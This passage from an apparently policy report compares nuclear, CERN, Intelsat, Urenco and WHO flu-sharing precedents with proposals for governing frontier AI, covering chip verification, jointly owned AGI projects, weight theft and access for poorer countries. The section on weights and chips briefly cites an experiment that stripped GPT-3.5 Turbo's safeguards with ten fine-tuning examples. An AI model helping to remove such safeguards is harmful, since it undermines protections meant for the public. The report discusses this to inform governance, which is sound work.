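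Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation. Over the decades, this work has made the agency a major supplier of nuclear assistance, much of it for medicine, farming and similar uses in developing countries. They found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is awkward for an agency meant both to promote nuclear technology and to prevent its military use, but it also suggests that the type of help matters a great deal.

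Miller (2017) disputed the broader claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that two political effects counteract this. A power programme attracts scrutiny, so other governments are more likely to discover secret weapons work and object to it. It also makes sanctions more damaging, because the country depends on foreign fuel and equipment.

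Fuhrmann measured agreements of all kinds and Miller measured power programmes, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. Results can also seem to conflict because weapons programmes are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country without civilian help has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and that help triples this to 0.6%. Over twenty years, the chance is about 4% without help and about 11% with it. One author could fairly report that help triples the annual risk, and another that nearly nine in ten recipients start no programme in that time. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so any estimate rests on very few cases.

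All sides agree that enrichment and plutonium technology is still the most dangerous thing to share. Civilian training does leave useful skills behind, but they disagree about how far dependence on suppliers offsets those skills. In AI, hosted access resembles fuel deliveries because the supplier can stop it, while training methods are more like enrichment technology because the recipient keeps them. The nuclear evidence therefore favours sharing the use of AI models over sharing the means of making them, as the simple model of a leader and a laggard also did.

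The treaty's overall effect is harder to measure. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. American alliances and pressure on individual governments also helped limit the spread, and nobody can know how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty.

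### Weights, chips and inspectors

Nuclear safeguards suit uranium and plutonium because both are scarce, hard to produce and possible to detect. By contrast, a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so material accounting would never show a loss. Turning a peaceful model into a dangerous one can also be very easy, whereas turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes an industrial plant. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

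Most serious proposals therefore count chips. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. Baker, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if states concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues are more guarded, because chips emit no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder to find, and because controlling chips does little once somebody has released a finished model's weights.

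| Nuclear step | Closest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare material and facilities | Register advanced chips, data centres and large training runs | Smuggled chips and undeclared sites |
| Balance the accounts | Compare chips sold with chips found | Copies of weights leave no gap |
| Seals and cameras | Hardware that reports tampering or confirms what is running | The methods are immature, and older chips lack them |
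| Inspection | Visit data centres and test models | Trade secrets; dangerous abilities that tests miss |
| Report to the Board | Report to an AI agency's members | Members may disagree about what counts as dangerous |
| Refer to the Security Council | The same | The United States and China both have vetoes |

Some checks could be less intrusive than a visit. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

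A significant quantity of plutonium is the same now as in 1970, but a threshold for computing power goes out of date. Belfield used 10^26 operations, a common limit in 2024 for closer scrutiny of a training run. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit gradually permits increasingly dangerous systems. Lowering the limit would bring in more companies and data centres, which would begin to remove the concentration that makes counting chips attractive.

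Private ownership seems to be a smaller obstacle than critics of the analogy suggest. Companies own many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, but governments sign the agreements and require the owners to comply. Expertise is a bigger obstacle, because AI companies understand their models better than any government does and can outbid an international agency for the people able to test them.

The larger mismatch is in who gets inspected. Under the NPT, countries without the bomb accept inspections, while the nuclear-armed states largely exempt themselves. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would have to begin with data centres in the two leading countries, the United States and China. A better precedent for that is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites. According to Hatz, Hickey's lesson from the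 treaty is that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. The treaty's inspectors could count missiles of a banned type, but the same chips in a data centre can serve a hospital by day and train a frontier model at night.

Governments also had time to adapt the nuclear rules, and six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. AI changes faster, since ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. An AI agency would therefore need rules that its technical staff could revise without a new treaty, but governments tend to resist giving international officials that much freedom.

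Many of the works in Hatz's review also note that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create a common fear. Belfield replies that the main governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that shared test results can supply better evidence. The nuclear taboo also took time to form. In 1955, less than two years after "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. Still, everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did, while much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from tests that governments can interpret differently.

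### Proposals for an AI agency and an AI treaty

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would copy the IAEA's main tasks by setting standards, monitoring compliance and widening access. It would grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes, first comparing their results and later auditing data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to comply by allowing only those whose regulation the agency had certified to import the most advanced chips. Access would therefore depend on compliance from the start, whereas India received its reactor before the suppliers wrote the rules.

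Two related proposals appear in Hatz's review. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits widely and together restrict supplies to countries that stay outside. The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with agreed norms for its use and a share of the benefits for everyone else. It might need less intrusive monitoring than a strict ban. Gomes wants an international body, with a role roughly like the IAEA's, to oversee controls built into chips.

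All these plans risk causing the kind of resentment that Article VI has caused. A club of advanced states would decide who may have chips, and it would be tempted to make exceptions for its friends, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India. Control over chip imports would give the agency influence over most countries, but little over the United States, whose companies design the chips, and its influence over China would shrink as Chinese manufacturing improves.

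Belfield rejects the charge that the IAEA has already failed, citing assessments that it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting non-compliance. That was a fair judgement in 2024, and Iran does not overturn it, since the agency did detect the problem. But none of these proposals resolves the difficulty created by the bombing of Iran's declared sites. An inspection system for AI depends on states declaring where their data centres are, and a government that expects an attack has a strong reason not to declare its best one. Some strategists, notably Hendrycks and colleagues, want to threaten such attacks to deter any attempt to dominate through AI.

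## Building and owning a model jointly

In joint development, the strongest form of sharing, several states pool money, computing power and staff to build a model they own together. A state with its own engineers in the data centre has less need for inspectors to tell it what happens there, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access by letter, as the US government did to European users in June 2026. But each owner has to accept some decisions it opposed and trust the others to keep secrets.

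No group of states has jointly built and owned a frontier model. The closest precedents are a physics laboratory, a satellite network and a company that enriches uranium.

### CERN: equal votes and open results

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, when accelerators were becoming too expensive for most of them to build alone. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member pays according to its national income and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds, and admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. A member can stay out of some programmes, but then it normally can't vote on them.

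For 2026, CERN set its 25 members' contributions at 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany's share is 252 million and Estonia's is 2.1 million, so Germany pays about 120 times as much for the same vote. Large members accept this partly because they lose nothing when a small one gets the results. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its findings generally available. A frontier model is useful to armies and worth a lot of money, so its main funders would be much less willing to accept equal votes. Belfield considers this military value a serious flaw in the comparison with CERN.

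The war in Ukraine disrupted CERN's cooperation with Russia, even though the laboratory has no military secrets. Russia was never a member, but its institutes began working formally with CERN in 1967 and continued through the Cold War. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion. In December 2023 its Council decided to let the five-year cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus run out, and CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Russian institutions would cease on 30 November 2024.

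About 90 of the scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year in Russian funding, and equipment worth another 50 million. They made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, which has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. Opponents of the exception point out that Russia provides nearly 80% of the institute's budget, while supporters want to keep one channel open.

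The break disrupted careers, but Moscow gained no secrets from it. A partner that left a frontier AI project would take home engineers who knew how to train the model.

### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

In 1962, Congress passed a law creating COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite network with other countries, though the United States could have built one alone. In 1964, eleven countries formed the organisation that became Intelsat, according to ITSO, the intergovernmental body that survives from it.

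Accounts of the American motive differ. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) says that no single company was willing to take the financial risk. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, argues instead that the US government feared the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly that served only rich countries. The government wanted to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did. The second account fits AI better, since companies are already building frontier models and a joint project would have to absorb, restrain or outspend them.

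Members invested in the network, paid to use it, and received a return on their capital and free access to the technical information. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed never to fall below 50.5%, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some European members had to agree. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% from other members to decide on budgets, contracts and launches, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

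Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. To move this quickly, the United States had to promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms later. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the network, and took management of Intelsat away from COMSAT.

Intelsat's membership grew to 85 countries in 1971, according to *Communication Breakdown*, and to 143 by 1999. By then private satellites and undersea cables offered the same service, so members no longer needed to own a network together, and the United States no longer had a Cold War reason to support a public one. Congress used access to the American market to push for privatisation, which took place in 2001. Intelsat was still profitable, and SpaceNews reported a net income of $504 million on revenue of $1.1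 billion in 2000.

### Urenco: shared secrets, and a theft

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations. Because the same machines can make material for bombs, the three governments organised their joint company, Urenco, around secrecy. They signed its founding treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, in March 1970.

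The treaty's text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, must agree unanimously before the company exports equipment or passes information to anyone outside the three countries. No member may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the venture. A government that wants to start its own commercial centrifuge research must first offer the project to the joint company and wait four months for an answer. After ten years a member can leave with a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and peaceful use continue.

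The arrangement has lasted as a business, but its secrecy failed within five years. Ownership is still divided into thirds, between the British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities, according to Urenco's *Governance*. Later treaties extended the Almelo conditions to the United States in 1992 and France in 2005.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he visited the Almelo plant within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. Urenco's three partner governments were supposed to approve any access by someone from a fourth country. *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British archive file on the affair, reports that a security officer failed to inform the joint body responsible and later had to retire.

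In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help. Later that year he spent 16 days translating the designs of an advanced German centrifuge. He got this work because of a misunderstanding about his clearance. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation. In October 1975, his employers moved him off enrichment work. That December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

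Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and, it seems, North Korea. The enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered in Iran in 2003 used Urenco's designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

It is unclear how early anyone could have stopped Khan. Laufer writes that the Dutch began watching him soon after he started work, because he asked about matters unrelated to his job, but according to the British file there were no grounds for suspicion before 1975. Either way, the unanimity rule gave no protection once a subcontractor's staff ignored it. The file also shows that officials mistakenly treated a security clearance as permission to see centrifuge designs, although the vetting was not designed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

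### Three designs for AI

Current proposals borrow from all three organisations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) starts from Intelsat and has the most detailed rules. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) is for mid-sized economies, without the United States. Belfield's plan, written in 2024 and posted in July 2025, is for an American-led partnership of allies and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme.

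| | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and eight other founders; others can join, including China | Mid-sized economies | The US, its allies and leading companies |
| Contributions | Members buy shares and receive returns | Money, computing power, data or staff | Governments and companies invest together |
| Control | Votes by shareholding, 52% for the US | Governments supervise, appointed managers run it | The US decides after consulting the others |
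| Who trains the model | One or more contracted companies | The partnership, at a few main sites | Companies working with the partnership |
| Frontier training elsewhere | Members ban it without the project's approval | Continues | The partnership eventually absorbs it |
| Main location | Half the computing power in the US, half in other founding countries | Member countries | The US |

Under Forethought's proposal, the founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make Chinese participation more likely, but could join later.

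Members would share the profits and be able to buy frontier chips. In exchange, they would not train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved the training and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Non-members that held back from frontier training would get hosted access, trade in AI products and some of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

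The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or setting limits on the model's values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

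The founders' consent is the more important safeguard, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Yet the complete draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the founders' consent, presumably by oversight.

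Two other safeguards would protect the partners if the United States tried to take over. Each founder's leadership could shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. The author doubts that Washington would accept the shutdown switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. The author also expects many of the details to be wrong, and has become less sure that an international project is desirable.

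Abecassis and colleagues argue that the mid-sized economies already have much of what they need. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and as of November 2025 the EU planned to have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, though this is a generous count because it includes a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. The partnership would share the cost of preparing training data and concentrate on reliable models for industries that cannot tolerate errors.

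The blueprint says in a note that its plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them from American companies. Members would therefore still depend on American hardware, though no longer on American models. This is still an improvement, because the US government would find it harder to disable installed chips than to block new deliveries.

Belfield's partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of chips, because other buyers would already have claimed the current one. It would train one pilot model and expand only if the pilot succeeded. Members would then use the model through central servers, or licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights under monitoring. Later the partnership might become the preferred or even the only buyer of the best chips, which would push private projects to join it. Belfield ranks this arrangement above a private or purely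 American project for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility.

### Europe's "CERN for AI"

In Europe, the phrase "CERN for AI" has covered several different plans. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering CERN-inspired proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared to CERN a public-private partnership that included the gigafactories, for which the EU planned €20 billion. That November the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot institute for AI in science that also draws on the CERN idea, with about €107 million.

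Only the gigafactories approach the size of a frontier project, and they are meant to give many companies and researchers computing power, not to train one jointly owned model. It is hard to find published evidence that European governments had agreed by December 2026 to build such a model.

### What a joint project would cost

Developers rarely publish how much they spend on computing power, but two sources give rough limits. Chan's total of $650 billion for four American companies in 2026 averages about $162 billion each. This is an upper limit for one developer, because large technology companies also use their data centres for other services and rent them to customers. Projections by Abecassis and colleagues give a lower limit of $6.8 billion in 2026 for a leading cluster and one training run. They warn that the underlying method is unreliable and note that Anthropic's chief executive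 had expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

Contributions to CERN for 2026 total about $1.5 billion, assuming $1.25 to the Swiss franc. The average company in Chan's group would spend that amount in less than four days.

Ten mid-sized economies (Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea, Spain, Australia and the Netherlands) have a combined output of roughly $28 trillion a year. CERN's members pay the laboratory about 0.006% of their own output.

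| Share of output | Amount raised each year | What it would match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006%, as for CERN | $1.7 billion | One leading training run in 2026, with no cluster to run it on |
| 0.1% | $28 billion | The projected leading cluster of 2028 and one training run ($27.2 billion) |
| 0.6% | $168 billion | The average planned spending of the four American companies in 2026 |

At 0.1% of GDP, Germany would pay about $5 billion a year, about 16 times its contribution to CERN. That is a lot for a research project but small compared with defence, for which NATO's long-standing target was 2% of GDP. The cluster would last several years, so much of the money in later years could go to experiments, salaries and replacement chips. Matching one of the American companies would take six times as much every year, which looks politically unrealistic.

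Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less. But a partnership that followed their example would probably end up some months behind, with a model little better than the free Chinese ones. Members would be paying mainly for control, including knowing that nobody else could withhold the next version.

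### Would it be too slow?

CERN's recent record supports the criticism that joint projects are slow. In May 2026 its members asked the management to prepare a decision on the next large accelerator, and they hope to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). If a joint AI project moved at that pace, several generations of models would be released before it had chosen a site.

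In response, Forethought cites Intelsat, which went from an American law to an international agreement in two years and launched a satellite the year after. A small group agreed on temporary rules and left the difficult questions for later. COMSAT had also ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. An AI project could save time in the same way by hiring an existing developer, but a partnership without the United States would have fewer experienced companies to choose from.

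*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes a quicker route: investors around the world would buy shares in the companies that already build frontier models, under stronger corporate governance rules. It presents this as more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat if AGI is near. Foreign shareholders would receive some of the profits, but they would have little protection against losing access to the models, since an export order binds a company regardless of who owns it.

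### Why would companies join?

Forethought proposes offering companies contracts for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and the chance to buy shares. Belfield would also let companies profit from the model. He considers nationalisation unlikely because it would cost trillions of dollars or lead to long court battles.

These offers were more attractive when Belfield wrote. He expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to put even a giant company's future at risk, so that it might welcome public money. The spending plans for 2026 suggest that the largest companies can build much of what they want without it. A government could still persuade them to join by offering faster permits and power connections, or force them to by controlling who may buy chips. Only the US government could do much of this to American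 companies. The mid-sized economies would be more likely to succeed with firms such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere, which cannot match American spending and so have more to gain from a shared cluster.

### Theft from a joint project

A joint project might reduce the number of places frontier model weights could be stolen from, and Forethought expects one project to be easier to guard than several competing ones. But each new partner brings more staff and contractors, and a single theft would expose everything the members had paid for. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bomb.

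He proposes putting the computing clusters in the United States and having American security agencies protect them. The RAND research institute has defined five security levels, and in 2024 no AI company met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against hostile states requires the fourth or fifth. Governments could impose measures that companies avoid, such as intrusive vetting, windowless workrooms and a ban on personal devices. But these measures would discourage many of the researchers whom Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract.

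Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights protects stored copies, but not the copy a computer has to assemble to run the model. It also doesn't stop people from sharing what they know. Khan took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, and an engineer at an AI contractor could remember training methods and take them abroad.

### Who would control the result?

If Forethought's plan succeeded, the joint project would have at least a temporary monopoly on the most powerful AI. The author lists abuse of that power as a drawback compared with well-regulated private companies. The counterargument is that the realistic alternative may be control by one government, and that partners who fear one another will insist on checks. Belfield adds that an American president would find it hard to launch a surprise attack with a system that several allies helped run. Adversaries might therefore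 find a joint project less threatening than an American one, particularly if its members shared edited safety results with them.

However, the allies in Belfield's proposal would have no formal votes. They could object or withdraw their money, which would give them influence while the project still needed their chips and engineers, but much less once the model was finished. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Intelsat's smaller members did better because the United States had agreed in advance to renegotiate, and because a global network needed ground stations in their countries. Using a finished AI model would require nothing comparable from its junior owners unless they held some of the chips or part of the key.

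## Access for countries with no frontier developer

A group of rich mid-sized economies could pay for a joint frontier model if they wanted one badly enough, but most countries could not. A single leading training run is projected to cost $1.1 billion in 2026, which is about 7% of Rwanda's annual output of about $15 billion. Countries in this position depend on what others are willing to sell, lend or give them.

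### What can be shared, and why

In a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Dennis and colleagues list three things that others can share with countries that have no frontier developer. The first is the means of building AI, including computing power, skills, data and knowledge of training methods. The second is the use of finished systems, and the third is money, such as a share of AI companies' profits.

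A donor can increase or cancel cloud computing credits as needs change, but chips it has shipped stay with the recipient. Skills also last, although the people who have them may emigrate. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of the population was online in 2023. Access to models does little for people without an internet connection, but money can reach them directly.

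The study also identifies three motives for sharing: economic development, technological self-determination and geopolitical interest. The motive largely determines the offer. Suppose a health ministry asks for help with its rural clinics. A donor interested in development would fund whatever treats the most patients per dollar, which might be a subscription to a foreign model. A donor interested in self-determination would train local engineers and pay for computers on which they could adapt a model. A government pursuing its geopolitical interests would offer its own companies' products to countries whose support it wanted, perhaps on condition that they bought nothing from a rival.

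GovAI's study points out that a donor's power to coerce a recipient is a drawback for anyone who values self-determination, but may attract a donor with geopolitical aims. It also considers whether sharing is necessary. By January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, so a programme that offers only ordinary access may add little to what the market already provides.

### What is on offer in 2026

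*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, 2025) proposed $1–3 billion to start the global fund that a UN advisory body had recommended. The money would give a group of the least prepared countries a minimum of computing power, data, skills and reusable models within two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

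If the fund were divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $11–33 million. The hospitals in the earlier example of a mid-sized country needed 64 chips, which would cost about $4 million at roughly $500,000 per eight-chip server. Even $11 million would therefore buy a useful number of chips, though staff and reliable electricity might cost more than the chips.

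One suggestion for financing the AI fund is that large technology platforms voluntarily contribute 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion, the fund's upper target, in a year at the higher rate would require $6 trillion of transactions, roughly the value of all the world's online retail sales. The lower rate would require $30 trillion. The UN's precedent is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, which is less than that target.

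UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). The UN's *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the work, lists one milestone, the submission of the financing report. A published record of anyone paying into the fund by December 2026 is hard to find.

Regional plans involve larger sums. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, but the UN warned that several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate initiative, AI 10 Billion, in February 2026. In October, UNDP (2026) described it as moving "from launch to delivery". According to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion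 Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026), it will start with five countries.

The American programme is further along, but its purpose is to sell American technology. President Trump created it in July 2025 to extend American leadership in AI and to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies. Each group offers a full package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and that the sellers will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal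 financing.

Being chosen for the programme does not guarantee a company a contract, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a single overseas deal and supply only the layers it needs. That should suit small countries better than a full package. In June, *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned against using the programme to approve deals the industry would pursue anyway.

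Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the American and Chinese strategies of July 2025. The United States planned to favour countries that joined its "AI alliance" and matched its export controls. China emphasised open models and help with skills. It has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which started with 29 signatories, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. A country can download a Chinese open-weight model without joining anything, although Chinese developers must make their models refuse some political questions. In 2024, China also promised to hold ten AI training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Independent evidence of what the participants learned is hard to find.

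Companies also make their own deals with governments. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion programme for Kenya that includes a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers. OpenAI began its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, aiming for ten projects at first. It expected partner countries to help pay for their data centres, which rules out most of the countries that the UN fund is meant for.

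| Channel | What it offers | Announced scale | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN global fund | Grants for basic computing power, data and skills | $1–3 billion | No contributions easily found |
| American export programme | Packages for sale, with government support for the sellers | 33 groups of companies | Chosen in November; second route just opened |
| China | Free open-weight models; training | Models open to all; ten courses | Models widely used; results of training unclear |
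| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | Digital infrastructure and support for developers | $1 billion | Announced in 2024; results unclear |

### The influenza contract

Unlike these channels, the World Health Organization (WHO)'s Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework gives poor countries limited rights. It grew out of a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members adopted the framework unanimously in May 2011. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls it the only functioning global system of its kind in public health.

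The exchange works like this:

1. A national laboratory finds a flu virus that could cause a pandemic and sends a sample to WHO's laboratory network. Seasonal flu does not count.
2. The network records each transfer of the sample in a public database. If it sends the sample to a company or university, a notice with the shipment says that the recipient must sign a contract with WHO.
3. The recipient chooses its commitments from a menu that depends on what it makes.
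4. Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year.

Under WHO's model contract, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options. Two are for vaccines: the company can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. These percentages are negotiable between 5% and 20%. A company making 100 million doses a month that chose both options at 10% would donate 10 million doses a month and reserve another 10 million for WHO to buy. Two similar options cover antivirals, and the last two involve licensing the company's technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair terms or free of royalties.

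Makers of other products, such as test kits, need to choose only one option, and universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostic products and 76 with academic and research institutions, 29 of which offered something voluntarily.

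WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that these contracts have secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Companies have paid $350 million in cash, which has supported work in 86 countries. IP-Watch (2018) reported that they had paid $142 million by the end of 2017, of which $79 million went to preparedness, $36 million to a reserve for the next pandemic and $27 million to running costs. If the $350 million total runs to the end of 2025, companies paid about $208 million in the eight years after 2017, or 93% of the $224 million due.

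That is a good payment record, but the manufacturers are not entirely satisfied. In November 2026 their international association demanded an audit of WHO's flu programme, according to International Health Policies' *IHP News 907* (2026). The vaccine commitments are untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A government could also override them by restricting exports in an emergency, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021 and the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

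### The unfinished pandemic annex

Governments are now trying to extend the exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its system for sharing samples and benefits to an annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. An early draft, analysed by KEI (2023), included an option for manufacturers to provide 20% of production, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. The adopted text keeps similar figures as a target.

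Governments missed their first deadline for the annex and in May 2026 extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). More than 80 states had proposed standard contracts that would tie access to benefits from the beginning. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations on early research would slow it down and tempt users to bypass the system.

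Genetic data makes this harder to settle because a laboratory can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without a physical sample, and anyone can copy a sequence once it is public. The African countries' proposal would let the country that found a virus keep control of the sample and the raw data. The EU's proposal would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access. Both proposals include binding contracts and an identifier that links each sequence to its original sample.

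Nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the next round in September asked for contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). That round ended without consensus, although delegates said positions were getting closer (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The November round did not finish the annex either, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States left WHO in January 2026, so even a finished annex would not bind the American government.

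### Could the same contract work for AI?

Indonesia had leverage in 2007 because vaccine makers needed a current sample of a virus circulating there. Flu viruses keep changing, so the makers would also need new samples later. A country seeking a similar contract with AI developers needs something the developers want, can't easily get elsewhere and will want again.

Training data gives these countries little leverage. Developers have taken much of their training text from the public web without signing any agreement, and some of the largest known collections contain more than 15 trillion tokens. A country that offered 100 million tokens of new text in its own language would add less than a thousandth of one per cent. The text would matter more for a product aimed at speakers of that language, but the country would lose its leverage once the developer had a copy, as happens when a country shares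 a genetic sequence. Dennis and colleagues describe a partial solution in which a public trust licenses data to developers for a percentage of their revenue. The trust would still need a way to prove which models had used its data.

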